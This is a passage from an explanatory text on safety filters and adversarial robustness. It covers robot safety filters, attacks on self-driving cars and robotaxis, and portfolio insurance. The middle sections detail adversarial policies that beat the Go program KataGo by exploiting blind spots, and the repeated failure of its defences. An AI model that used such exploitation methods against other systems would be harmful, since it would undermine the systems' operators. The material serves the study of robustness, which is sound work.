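The matrix $A_\tau$ describes what remains of a deviation after one step of feedback. $D$ contains every disturbance within the bound, $B_\tau$ describes the effect of a disturbance on the state, and $E_\tau$ accounts for the error from treating the dynamics as linear. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The filter accepts the command if the car avoids failure everywhere in these sets and the feedback never requires more than the motors can deliver. Otherwise the car follows the last recovery that passed the check.

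Suppose a robot moves in one dimension, the feedback halves any deviation at each step, and a disturbance then adds up to 1 cm in either direction. The largest possible deviation is 1 cm after one step, 1.5 cm after two and 1.75 cm after three, and it never exceeds 2 cm. Without feedback, this maximum would grow by 1 cm per step and reach 50 cm after 50 steps, so the filter would reject almost every path.

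Suppose an obstacle sits 1.6 cm to the left of the path. The check against all disturbances rejects the path. But training may have produced an opponent that alternates between pushing left and right. That opponent never moves the car more than 1 cm, so the path would pass a simulated game against it. An opponent that keeps pushing left would drive the car into the obstacle on the third step.

Hsu and colleagues prove that once a command passes the full check, the car stays safe for $H+1$ steps under every disturbance within the bound. A badly trained fallback policy makes commands fail the check more often, but it cannot make an unsafe command pass. Each later command that passes restarts the $H+1$-step guarantee. If none passes before the recovery runs out, the filter hands control to the fallback policy without any guarantee. Permanent safety also requires the recovery to end inside a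 backup set.

The car experiment compared this check with two that need less computation. Hsu and colleagues chose 395 starting states from which the fallback policy could stay safe but the nominal controller would fail, and attacked the car with the exact worst-case opponent. With recoveries of 50 steps, or five seconds, the full check kept the car safe in every run. A filter that simulated one game against the trained opponent kept it safe in 99% of runs, and a filter that relied on the sign of the critic's estimate did so in 94%. Requiring the critic's estimate to exceed a small positive margin raised that 94% to 100%, but someone has to tune the margin by hand and no theorem supports it. The theorem for the full check also holds only if the bound on the linearisation error is correct. The filter allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance bound by 5%, so the theorem covers those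 runs only if 5% was enough.

### One simulated match for a walking robot

The full check is cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the check overrode the nominal controller about five times as often as the exact filter did. For walking robots, the paper instead uses one simulated match against the trained opponent, which takes less computation.

Nguyen and colleagues describe their robot with 36 numbers: the position and orientation of its torso, the angles of its 12 joints, and how fast each of these is changing. The opponent can push any point of the torso in any direction with a force of up to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. The robot fails if any part other than a foot touches the ground. The backup set consists of low stances on all four feet, which a simple controller can hold. They chose this set by trial and did not prove that the robot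 can stay in it.

They train the policies with ISAACS but change the aim of the game, so that the robot has to reach the backup set as well as avoid falling. Let $b(x)$ be a number that is zero or positive exactly in the backup set. The value function then follows the rule

$$V_{\text{new}}(x)=\min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max\big\{b(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{\text{old}}(x')\big\}\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows from $x$, $u$ and $d$. The robot wins if it is in the backup set now or can get there later, but a fall on the way cancels the win. This change proved essential on the real robot. Policies that had trained only to avoid falling overreacted and flipped it over before anyone had pulled on it.

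While the robot walks, a computer simulates the next three seconds about 3.5 times per second. As in Model Predictive Shielding, the filter allows the proposed command only if the simulated robot can then reach the backup set without falling. Unlike in that method, the trained opponent attacks throughout the simulation. The whole computation runs on a single processor core.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on a Spirit S40, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. In one test, people tugged at the walking robot with a rope attached to a force gauge. In the other, the robot crossed a 15-degree slope and two foam mounds, 5 and 15 cm high, although it had been trained only on flat ground. The researchers compared the filter with the nominal controller alone and with a filter that relied on the critic.

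| | Nominal controller alone | Critic filter | Gameplay filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging runs without a fall | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 6 of 16 | 22 of 28 | 53 of 56 |
| Tugs of up to about 55 N withstood | 1 of 5 | 10 of 15 | 33 of 35 |
| Uneven-ground runs without a fall | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to cross uneven ground | 16.4 s | 33.5 s | 41.2 s |

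With the gameplay filter, the weakest tug that made the robot fall had a peak force of 52.7 N, just above the bound. With the critic filter, the robot fell under a 40 N tug. The gameplay filter made the robot safer on uneven ground, but successful crossings took about two and a half times as long as without a filter.

On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the advantage was small. The gameplay filter prevented a fall in eight of ten runs, and the manufacturer's walking controller did so in seven. Neither robot fell in the five runs where the tugs stayed within 50 N. Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons, because nobody can exactly repeat a tug by hand.

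### Safe against one opponent, or against all of them

In a simulated match, a fall proves more than survival does. If the simulated robot falls and the simulator is accurate, some pattern of forces within the bound would bring down the real robot unless the filter intervened. The filter can also record which fall it was preventing. If the simulated robot survives, the match shows only that it withstood one opponent, and other forces within the bound might still bring it down.

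Let $J(\pi,d)$ be the smallest safety margin when the controller $\pi$ meets the disturbance policy $d$, and let $\hat d$ be the trained opponent. Then

$$\min_{d} J(\pi,d)\ \le\ J(\pi,\hat d),$$

where the minimum runs over all disturbance policies within the bound. A robust guarantee needs the left side to be zero or more, but the simulation measures the right side. A better-trained opponent brings the two closer together without revealing how far apart they still are.

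In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new opponent to defeat each controller, then played 1,000 matches between every controller and every opponent from the same starting states. With the gameplay filter, the robot stayed up in 84% of matches against forces drawn at random from within the bound. Against opponents trained to defeat one of the other controllers, it stayed up in 35% to 45%. Against the opponent trained to defeat the gameplay filter, it stayed up in 3%.

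Some of those starting states may be impossible for any controller to recover from. Nobody can compute the exact recoverable set for a system with 36 variables, so the 3% does not show how much better a filter could do. The critic filter succeeded in 44% of matches against its own specialised opponent, but in only 10% against the opponent trained on the gameplay filter. Its own opponent was weaker, so the 44% does not show that the critic filter is the safer of the two.

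The relevant figure depends on what pushes the robot. The result against random forces is a reasonable guide to wind and rough ground, which do not target weak spots. An adaptive opponent with a copy of the filter and a simulator could do what Nguyen and colleagues did. They conclude that the method should not be in sole charge of a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

### How KataGo lost to weak players

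In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. The rules fix exactly what an opponent can do, so a simulated game has no modelling error. If a program trained against strong opponents loses to a new one, the new opponent cannot have won by breaking the assumed limits.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo with 4,096 visits per move is much stronger than the best human players.

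The attackers were trained against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. An attacker made only legal moves. During training, it could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not inspect the network's weights. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker started to win.

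The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game when the scoring rules favoured the attacker. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 95.7% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits and 97.3% against the original. More search reduced KataGo's losses, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

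The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats strong players. A program's results against strong opponents therefore do not show how it will do against a weak one trained to exploit its mistakes.

The attack also works without access to the target program. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else ran on a public server. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, without having trained against it.

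### Three defences and new attackers

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new network, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

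Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this defence through two more rounds. KataGo's December 2023 network had at least twice as much training on ring positions as the one from May. They trained a new ring attacker against the December network, and it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They started a separate attacker from an early version so that it would explore other ideas. It learned to set up a new kind of position, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no good reason and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attacker was trained with 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it did less well when KataGo searched more.

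In February 2024 the developers added positions from both attacks to the training. Another ring attacker then won 56% of games at 65,536 visits against the May 2024 network. Its rings were larger and more elongated than the original ones, but human players find both kinds equally easy to handle.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this cycle for a total of nine rounds. When KataGo was training, it played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and could still beat earlier attackers. But the last attacker won 42% of games against the last version of KataGo at 65,536 visits.

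They also trained a new attacker that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and longer training did not help. By contrast, the original attacker had beaten the original KataGo at high visit counts soon after beating it at low ones. The nine rounds had therefore made this kind of attack harder but had not prevented it.

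The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. Its developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this test fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. After some further training, a ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against this program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, so convolution was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does, and so has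 little incentive to explore such positions.

Defenders have some reason for hope, because training KataGo to beat a particular known attack took little computing power each time, and in the nine-round experiment the attackers used 18 times as much as the defence. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might remove the vulnerability, and that faster ways of finding attacks would help to build one. They also suggest updating a program while attackers are probing it, although learning against an opponent who is also learning has limits. None of this amounts to a robust guarantee. A defence that makes a successful attack take ten times as much computing power is useful, but it protects only against opponents who cannot or will not use that much.

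### From the board to the robot

The Go results are evidence against treating success in training as proof of safety, but not against the full check in ISAACS. KataGo has no backup set, its search follows promising moves instead of covering every reply, and it does not compute sets of possible deviations as the robot car's filter does. The theorem behind that filter would also hold against a newly trained opponent, under the same assumptions.

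Physical limits make such a check possible. A force of 50 N can move a robot of known mass only so far in a tenth of a second, so a filter can bound the damage and recalculate before it grows. In Go, a single stone can determine whether a large group is captured, and an attacker can spend most of a game preparing the position. A filter that looked only a few moves ahead would often detect the danger too late.

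Physical limits protect a robot only if its filter uses them to cover every disturbance. The gameplay filter does not, and its 3% result came from a simulation in which opponents could only apply forces within the bound. That simulation is more direct evidence about robots than any result in Go, but the Go results also show what happened after a repair. KataGo's defenders added the new attacks to its training, and it lost again to the next attacker. The robot experiment stopped after training one specialised opponent per filter.

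Work published in 2026 extends both the defences and the attacks. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, study tasks whose equations nobody can write down, such as sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. Their robot arm learns from camera images to predict the results of its actions. Instead of applying a force, the simulated opponent chooses the worst prediction that is still plausible given the recorded data. In tests on a real arm, this method cut the safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. Because the disturbance bound comes from the recorded data, it covers oil on the spatula better than a person who starts to interfere after the data were collected. On the attack side, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not an Accident*, report that ordinary task requests led simulated and real humanoid robots into states that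 their safety filters could not handle.

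## Self-driving cars that always yield

A self-driving car meets the same pedestrians and drivers day after day, and they can learn what it does. A car designed to allow for everything those people are physically able to do could hardly move in traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, give the example of a car with other cars close on every side. Nothing it does can stop one of them from driving into it. They propose that designers assume only that other road users stay within reasonable limits.

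### Reasonable limits in place of physical ones

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, turns tort law's duty of care into formulas. This duty obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident and should compensate for the reasonable mistakes of other drivers. If every car followed the rules, there would be no accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also want the rules to permit agile driving, because an overly defensive car confuses human drivers and blocks traffic.

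For a car following another in the same lane, RSS sets a minimum distance of

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The rear car travels at $v_r$, takes $\rho$ seconds to react, may still accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at $b$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$. This is the gap from the earlier two-car example with an allowance for a follower that is still speeding up when the leader brakes. If the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s², the 25 m gap in that example grows to about 29 m.

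When the distance falls below the minimum, RSS requires the rear car to stop accelerating within its reaction time and then brake at $b$ or harder until the distance is safe again. Similar rules cover sideways distance and junctions. A car with the right of way must still brake for someone who fails to yield.

The prescribed response is a backup controller, the minimum distance is its trigger point, and the reasonable limits are its disturbance bound. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that the same-lane rule prevents collisions. The bound in RSS describes what other drivers may reasonably do, whereas for the pursuing aircraft it described what the opponent was able to do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help choose the numbers. A driver who brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ can still cause a crash, but the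 RSS car is not to blame. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the RSS line between assertive and aggressive driving social, since it depends on what a particular society accepts.

People can change what they accept and do once the cars arrive, and earlier test results will not show it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take 30 billion miles of driving to support a claim of one fatal accident per billion hours, and that any change to the planning software would restart the count. Simulation does not avoid the problem, because a simulator may predict the accident rate correctly for one way of driving and wrongly for the next. The new way may include an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and that the simulator does not model. The same reasoning applies to a way of driving that people learn to exploit.

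Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, point out that RSS covers short-term reactions but not road users' longer-term planning. How much this omission matters depends on the situation. If a driver on a motorway cuts in 15 m ahead of the car in the example, the car has to drop back about 14 m, which delays it by 0.7 s at 20 m/s. One such driver a minute would slow the car by about 1%, but at a pedestrian crossing the delay has no such limit.

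### The freezing robot problem

A robot that stops for everyone in a crowded place may never get through, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) write that the problem arises because people quickly learn they can push in front of such a robot at any time.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used a game of chicken to predict what would happen at crosswalks. Each player wants the other to give way, and both do badly if neither does. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian in this model yields to a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car, because the pedestrian knows the car will not be drunk or distracted and will obey the law.

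A short calculation shows why reliability matters so much. Suppose that crossing first saves a pedestrian $g$ seconds, that she would give up $C$ seconds of her time to avoid a collision, and that the car fails to stop with probability $p$. Crossing first pays if $(1-p)g>pC$, that is, if

$$p<\frac{g}{g+C}.$$

With $g=10$ seconds and $C$ a million seconds, or about 12 days, the threshold is roughly 1 in 100,000. The pedestrian waits for a driver who fails to stop once in 10,000 times, but walks out in front of a car that fails once in a million. More reliable braking therefore changes her behaviour once the failure rate falls below the threshold.

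The delay to the car can grow very quickly. Suppose that pedestrians who never wait arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second, and that the car needs $\tau$ seconds with nobody stepping out. Its average wait is then

$$\frac{e^{\lambda\tau}-1-\lambda\tau}{\lambda}\ \text{seconds}.$$

If the car needs a 6 s gap between people, it hits nobody, but its average wait grows from about 2 s when one person arrives every 10 s to 32 s when one arrives every 2 s, and to more than six minutes when one arrives every second.

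Millard-Ball does not regard all of this as a loss. Pedestrians gain some of the time that a car's passengers lose. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a Planetizen post adapted from his paper, describes two possible responses. Cities could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off pavements and enforcing jaywalking laws. They could also give more streets to pedestrians and have cars drop their passengers at the edge of busy districts.

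### When people copy what pays

A self-driving car that always yields may lose time. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, argue that always yielding can also reduce safety. In their model, people meet automated cars repeatedly, and each side is either cautious or aggressive in each encounter. Let $r_{CA}$ be the average reward to a cautious person who meets an aggressive car, and define $r_{AC}$, $r_{CC}$ and $r_{AA}$ in the same way, with the person's behavior first. The encounter is a game of chicken when a person does better by being aggressive toward a cautious car ($r_{AC}>r_{CC}$) and cautious toward an aggressive one ($r_{CA}>r_{AA}$).

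If the car is cautious in a fraction $q$ of encounters, a person who is cautious instead of aggressive gains on average

$$\Delta(q)=q\,(r_{CC}-r_{AC})+(1-q)\,(r_{CA}-r_{AA}).$$

People gradually switch to whichever behaviour pays more. In the simplest of the three learning rules that Zhang and colleagues combine, the fraction $p$ of cautious people changes at the rate

$$\dot p=\Delta(q)\,p\,(1-p).$$

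A car that always yields has $q=1$, so $\Delta(1)=r_{CC}-r_{AC}$, which is negative. The fraction of cautious people therefore falls towards zero, unless everyone was cautious at the start. The other two rules lead to the same result.

Each encounter also carries a risk of a crash, $w_{CC}$ if both sides are cautious and $w_{CA}$ if exactly one is. When the car always yields, the average risk is

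$$W=p\,w_{CC}+(1-p)\,w_{CA},$$

which approaches $w_{CA}$ as $p$ falls to zero. Whether the roads become more dangerous depends on which of the two risks is larger.

Zhang and colleagues calculated both for a simulated narrow road with gravel on either side. Two cautious vehicles slow down and pass side by side on the paved part. If only one is aggressive, it takes the middle at full speed and forces the other to crawl along the gravel. They produced four types of encounter by changing the speeds, the fuel cost and the size of random steering and speed errors.

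| Type | Crash risk, both cautious | Crash risk, people aggressive and car yields | Change in risk | Change in combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | +40% | −12% |
| B | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | −9% | −36% |
| C | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | +26% | +13% |
| D | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | −23% | +23% |

In type A, which Zhang and colleagues compare to a junction with stop signs, the aggressive person gains less than the yielding car loses, and crashes become 40% more likely. In type D, which they compare to changing lanes at high speed, exploitation makes the encounter safer and raises the combined reward. Types B and D have larger random errors. The likely reason for the added safety is that, with such errors, two vehicles side by side often drift onto the gravel at speed, whereas an aggressive one in the middle has room on both sides and the yielding one is already going slowly. Always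 yielding therefore makes some encounters more dangerous, but not all.

The crashes in this simulation come from driving too fast on gravel, not from the two vehicles hitting each other. The rise in type A therefore doesn't contradict a proof that the yielding car avoids collisions with others, because such a proof doesn't cover this risk. The model also assumes that people notice their own rewards but not the crash risk, which is plausible for an event that happens about once in a thousand encounters. Drivers who did notice it might become more careful.

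Zhang and colleagues base their account of human behaviour partly on experiments on cooperation. In one, bots that always cooperated joined networks of people, and most of the people who dealt with them eventually stopped cooperating. In another, people cooperated less once they realised they were dealing with a machine. Both experiments were laboratory games in which a selfish choice could not injure anyone.

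### A threat not to yield

The same equations suggest a remedy. Caution pays for people whenever $\Delta(q)$ is positive, which happens when the car yields in less than a fraction

$$q^*=\frac{r_{CA}-r_{AA}}{(r_{CA}-r_{AA})+(r_{AC}-r_{CC})}$$

of encounters. Zhang and colleagues propose a car that aims for this fraction and yields less often when people become more aggressive. They prove that people's behaviour then settles at the best point that satisfies a chosen limit on risk.

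The required threat is often large. The type A rewards give $q^*=0.74$, so the car has to be aggressive in 26% of encounters. In type B, where people lose much more from a clash, 5% is enough. In type C they lose so little that the car has to be aggressive in nearly 99% of encounters. Once everyone in type A has become cautious, the crash risk is 0.00086 with the threat, compared with 0.00109 if the car always yields. At the start, however, the threat raises the risk. If 90% of people are cautious to begin with, as in the simulation, the equations give an initial risk of 0.00093 with the threat and 0.00081 without it.

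Soni and Fox use a game called Sequential Chicken, in which the threat can be much smaller because the players get many chances to settle the conflict. A pedestrian and a car approach the same point, and on each turn both simultaneously choose whether to go fast or slow. If one goes fast and the other slow, the fast one passes first and the conflict ends. If both choose the same speed, they stay on course to collide.

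A simplified version shows how the game works. Let $d$ be the cost of passing second and $c$ the expected cost to each player if the conflict is still unsettled after this turn. If the other player slows with probability $s$, going fast costs $(1-s)c$ on average, and going slow costs $sc+(1-s)d$. In equilibrium the two must be equal, since otherwise each player would always choose the cheaper one. This gives

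$$s=\frac{c-d}{2c-d},\qquad c_{\text{earlier}}=\frac{c^2}{2c-d},$$

where $c_{\text{earlier}}$ is the expected cost one turn earlier. The calculation starts from the collision, which costs $C$, and works backwards.

If passing second costs 1 s and a collision costs as much as losing 100 s, each player slows with a probability of about 22% eight turns before the collision point and about 50% on the last turn. Somebody nearly always gives way in time. With a long enough approach, the chance of a collision is

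$$\frac{d}{2C-d},$$

which is 1 in 199 here. If a collision costs as much as a million seconds, it is about 1 in two million. The threat can therefore be very small when both sides care a great deal about avoiding a collision, but it never disappears.

### An experiment with a real vehicle

Earlier tests of Sequential Chicken used board games, people walking towards each other and virtual reality. Soni and Fox describe their test as the first with a physical autonomous vehicle. They asked 27 volunteers to walk across the vehicle's path 20 times each. They told the volunteers that the vehicle would change its speed, either to let them pass or to try to pass first.

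The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, carries one person and tracks pedestrians with a depth camera. Twice a second, its controller checked whether its path and a pedestrian's were about to conflict. If they were, it chose full speed or half speed at random, with probabilities set by the equilibrium strategy. Soni and Fox set the controller's penalty for a collision at 100 s.

For safety, Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and slowed the volunteers to roughly 0.4 m/s by making them put one foot on every floor tile. A passenger held down a switch throughout that cut the power at once when released. This passenger was the only safeguard against hitting a volunteer, because Soni and Fox had removed pedestrians from the images used by the vehicle's ordinary obstacle avoidance. If that system had been able to detect pedestrians, the threat of a collision would not have been credible.

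The recordings contained 572 conflicts between a pedestrian and the vehicle. Pedestrians went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, so this split is weak evidence of who is bolder. When the vehicle did not give way, the proportion of pedestrians who had yielded rose from almost none at 4 m from the collision point to almost all close to it. The model predicts a curve of this shape.

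In the best fit, pedestrians treated a collision as equivalent to a delay of only 3 s. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. They suggest that people may have been avoiding an uncomfortable near miss, and that they trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle. The vehicle was also slow, so it was unlikely to hurt them.

The passenger cut the power three times. All three volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have behaved less aggressively without this safeguard. Nobody was hurt, but the volunteers had adapted in a small way to a backup controller by taking more risks.

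Soni and Fox's experiment shows that people facing a slow vehicle that sometimes refuses to yield behave much as the model predicts, at least when both move in straight lines and one passenger can stop everything. It does not show that the threat improved the vehicle's progress, because they did not run a comparison with a vehicle that always yields.

### Objections to the threat

The threat means that the car will sometimes drive on when it could have stopped. Suppose a car has one contested crossing per hour, and both sides consider a collision as bad as losing a million seconds. The formula above then gives one collision per two million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Most collisions at low speed are not fatal, but a manufacturer would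 still have to defend a collision that it had programmed the car to risk. It would struggle to reconcile that programming with the duty of care in RSS, which requires the car never to cause an accident.

People also step into the road without meaning to exploit the car. They may be children, blind, or looking at a phone, and the car often cannot detect this. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses a father and daughter at the roadside as a car approaches. In the best equilibrium for the car, it keeps its speed and they wait. If they step out, even rarely, the car hits them at high speed, which scores −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Keeping speed deters people who notice the car and weigh the risk, but it can injure people who do neither.

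A car could bluff. Sarkar and colleagues describe drivers with the right of way who start off sharply to discourage others from taking it, then back down if that fails. A safety filter can allow this as long as the car can still stop in time. But once people learn that the car always backs down, they have no reason to wait, and the freezing robot problem returns. Starting off sharply deters people who know the software only if the car sometimes keeps going when they don't yield.

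Soni and Fox consider deterring people with penalties smaller than a collision. People dislike it when a vehicle comes very close, so a car could discourage them by entering their personal space without touching them. It could do this more often than it could hit them, and with much less harm. But it would have to drive close to people on purpose, which leaves less room for error if someone stumbles. The law also limits experiments like theirs, which may not let a vehicle hit a volunteer, however slowly it moves.

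### Caution near automated cars

So far, there is some evidence that people are more careful near automated cars than near other traffic. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines near-conflicts in Argoverse 2, a public set of traffic recordings from six American cities. It compares 411 encounters between pedestrians and the automated test car that made the recordings with 2,404 involving human-driven cars. Pedestrians walked at an average of 1.08 m/s near the test car and 1.28 m/s near human-driven cars, and they reacted sooner to the test car's movements.

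Pu and colleagues also simulated encounters. They trained one model of pedestrians on the encounters with the test car and another on the encounters with human drivers, then generated 29,934 conflicts with each. The simulated pedestrians gave way in 46% of avoidance events with automated cars and 37% with human-driven ones. When both the car and the pedestrian were moving faster than 3.5 m/s, they came within two seconds of colliding in 77% of encounters with automated cars and 85% with human-driven ones. The simulated cars followed recorded paths and did not respond to the pedestrians, so these figures cannot show what happens when each side adapts to the other.

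Neither the recordings nor the simulations refute the prediction that people will learn to exploit cars that yield. The test car had conspicuous sensors on its roof, and most pedestrians had probably seen few cars like it. In Zhang and colleagues' model, people become aggressive only after enough encounters to be sure that the car will give way. Earlier work that Pu and colleagues review fits this explanation. In field experiments, pedestrians often waited for an automated car to slow down before they crossed, and in a virtual-reality study they trusted automated cars more when the cars drove defensively. Caution may fade as people gain experience, but showing this would require following the same neighbourhoods over several years.

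### Robotaxis on city streets

People have already learned to stop robotaxis on purpose. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed robotaxi expansion discovered that putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet would make it stop and stay stopped until someone removed the cone. They did not need to understand the software, and they took almost no risk. The stationary car was not about to hit anyone, so the immediate harm was delay for its passengers and any traffic behind it.

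Stopping can also put passengers in danger. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), drawing on a New York Times report, describes an attack on a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco in January 2026. A man punched the windows and screamed at the three passengers for about six minutes, and the car did not move while he stood close to it. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay inside and did not take control of the car remotely. The car drove off when he stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors.

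A stationary car belongs in the backup set only if standing still is safe. That is usually true when the danger is a collision, but not when someone outside is trying to get in. The cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles did not run anyone over, as guaranteed, but their passengers were exposed to a danger that the guarantee did not cover. Driving away might have protected the passengers but injured the attacker or a bystander. One of the Los Angeles passengers nevertheless told the New York Times that he had felt safer than he would have with a human driver, who might have panicked and told him to hand over his wallet.

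SFist also reports that Waymo's software has become somewhat more aggressive and human-like since its cars first appeared in San Francisco, although they remain very cautious near crosswalks. More assertive driving may make the cars harder to exploit, but the SFist article does not show that pedestrians changed their behaviour in response, or that Waymo changed the software because people were exploiting its cars.

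Self-driving cars can be unsafe even when no one is exploiting their tendency to yield. The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious* (2026) mentions recalls to stop Waymo's cars from driving into construction zones, flooded roads, gates and telephone poles. It also describes a Waymo travelling at 17 mph that braked hard but hit a nine-year-old who had run into the street outside a school in Santa Monica. The child was not seriously injured.

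The collision set off an argument about how assertively the cars should drive. Waymo said that its car had slowed to 6 mph before impact and that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. Debes (2026), a retired accident reconstructionist, replied in a letter to the same newspaper, *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, that neither a human nor a robot should have been going that fast there. He calculated that the car would probably have stopped just in time from 16 mph. A rough check supports him, because stopping distance under steady braking grows with the square of the speed, so a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped in the same distance from $\sqrt{17^2-6^2}\approx 15.9$ mph.

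Debes proposes a limit of 10 mph when passing stopped cars, because a pedestrian may step out from behind them. The limit would delay passengers slightly on every street with stopped traffic. It would also make stepping in front of the self-driving cars less risky, since a car at 10 mph can stop in time for almost anyone.

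## Portfolio insurance in the crash of October 1987

Many American pension funds in the 1980s adopted a backup controller called portfolio insurance, which was meant to protect a fund by selling some of its shares. Those sales could lower the price of the shares the fund still held, whereas a car that brakes does not make the car in front brake harder. In October 1987 the funds using portfolio insurance all had to sell at once.

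An insured fund holds shares while prices are high and moves into cash as they fall, to keep its total value from dropping below a chosen floor. In 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *New ‘Program’ Trading Alters Face of Market* credited the idea to a Los Angeles firm, Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates, and reported that such programmes covered $30 billion of pension assets. By October 1987 they covered $60 billion to $90 billion, according to the Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988), the result of President Reagan's inquiry into the crash. The report also found that pension managers who adopted the insurance typically put more money into shares, because they expected to get out quickly if the market fell sharply.

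### Copying a put option

A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a fixed date. An investor who owns a share and a put at 90 will have at least 90 on that date, however far the share falls. Portfolio insurers usually tried to produce the same result by trading instead of buying puts, using a method that goes back to the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes.

Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 80 next month, and that cash earns no interest. The share and the put together will be worth 120 or 90. A fund with $n$ shares and $c$ in cash will be worth the same if

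$$120n+c=120,\qquad 80n+c=90 .$$

The solution is $n=0.75$ and $c=30$. This portfolio costs 105 today, so the protection costs 5, and the fund doesn't need anyone to sell it a put.

Real prices can change at any moment, so the fund has to keep recalculating. For each share it wants to insure, it holds

$$N(d)\ \text{shares},\qquad d=\frac{\ln(S/K)+\sigma^2\tau/2}{\sigma\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $S$ is the share price, $K$ the floor, $\tau$ the time left in years and $\sigma$ the volatility, which measures how much the price typically moves in a year. $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a floor of 90, a year to go and a volatility of 20%, the fund holds 0.73 shares when the price is 100, 0.54 at 90 and 0.31 at 80. A fall from 100 to 90 therefore makes it sell just over a quarter of its shares. The Task Force reports that a typical insurance model called for selling more than 20% of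 a portfolio after a 10% fall.

### A fund of 100 with a floor of 90

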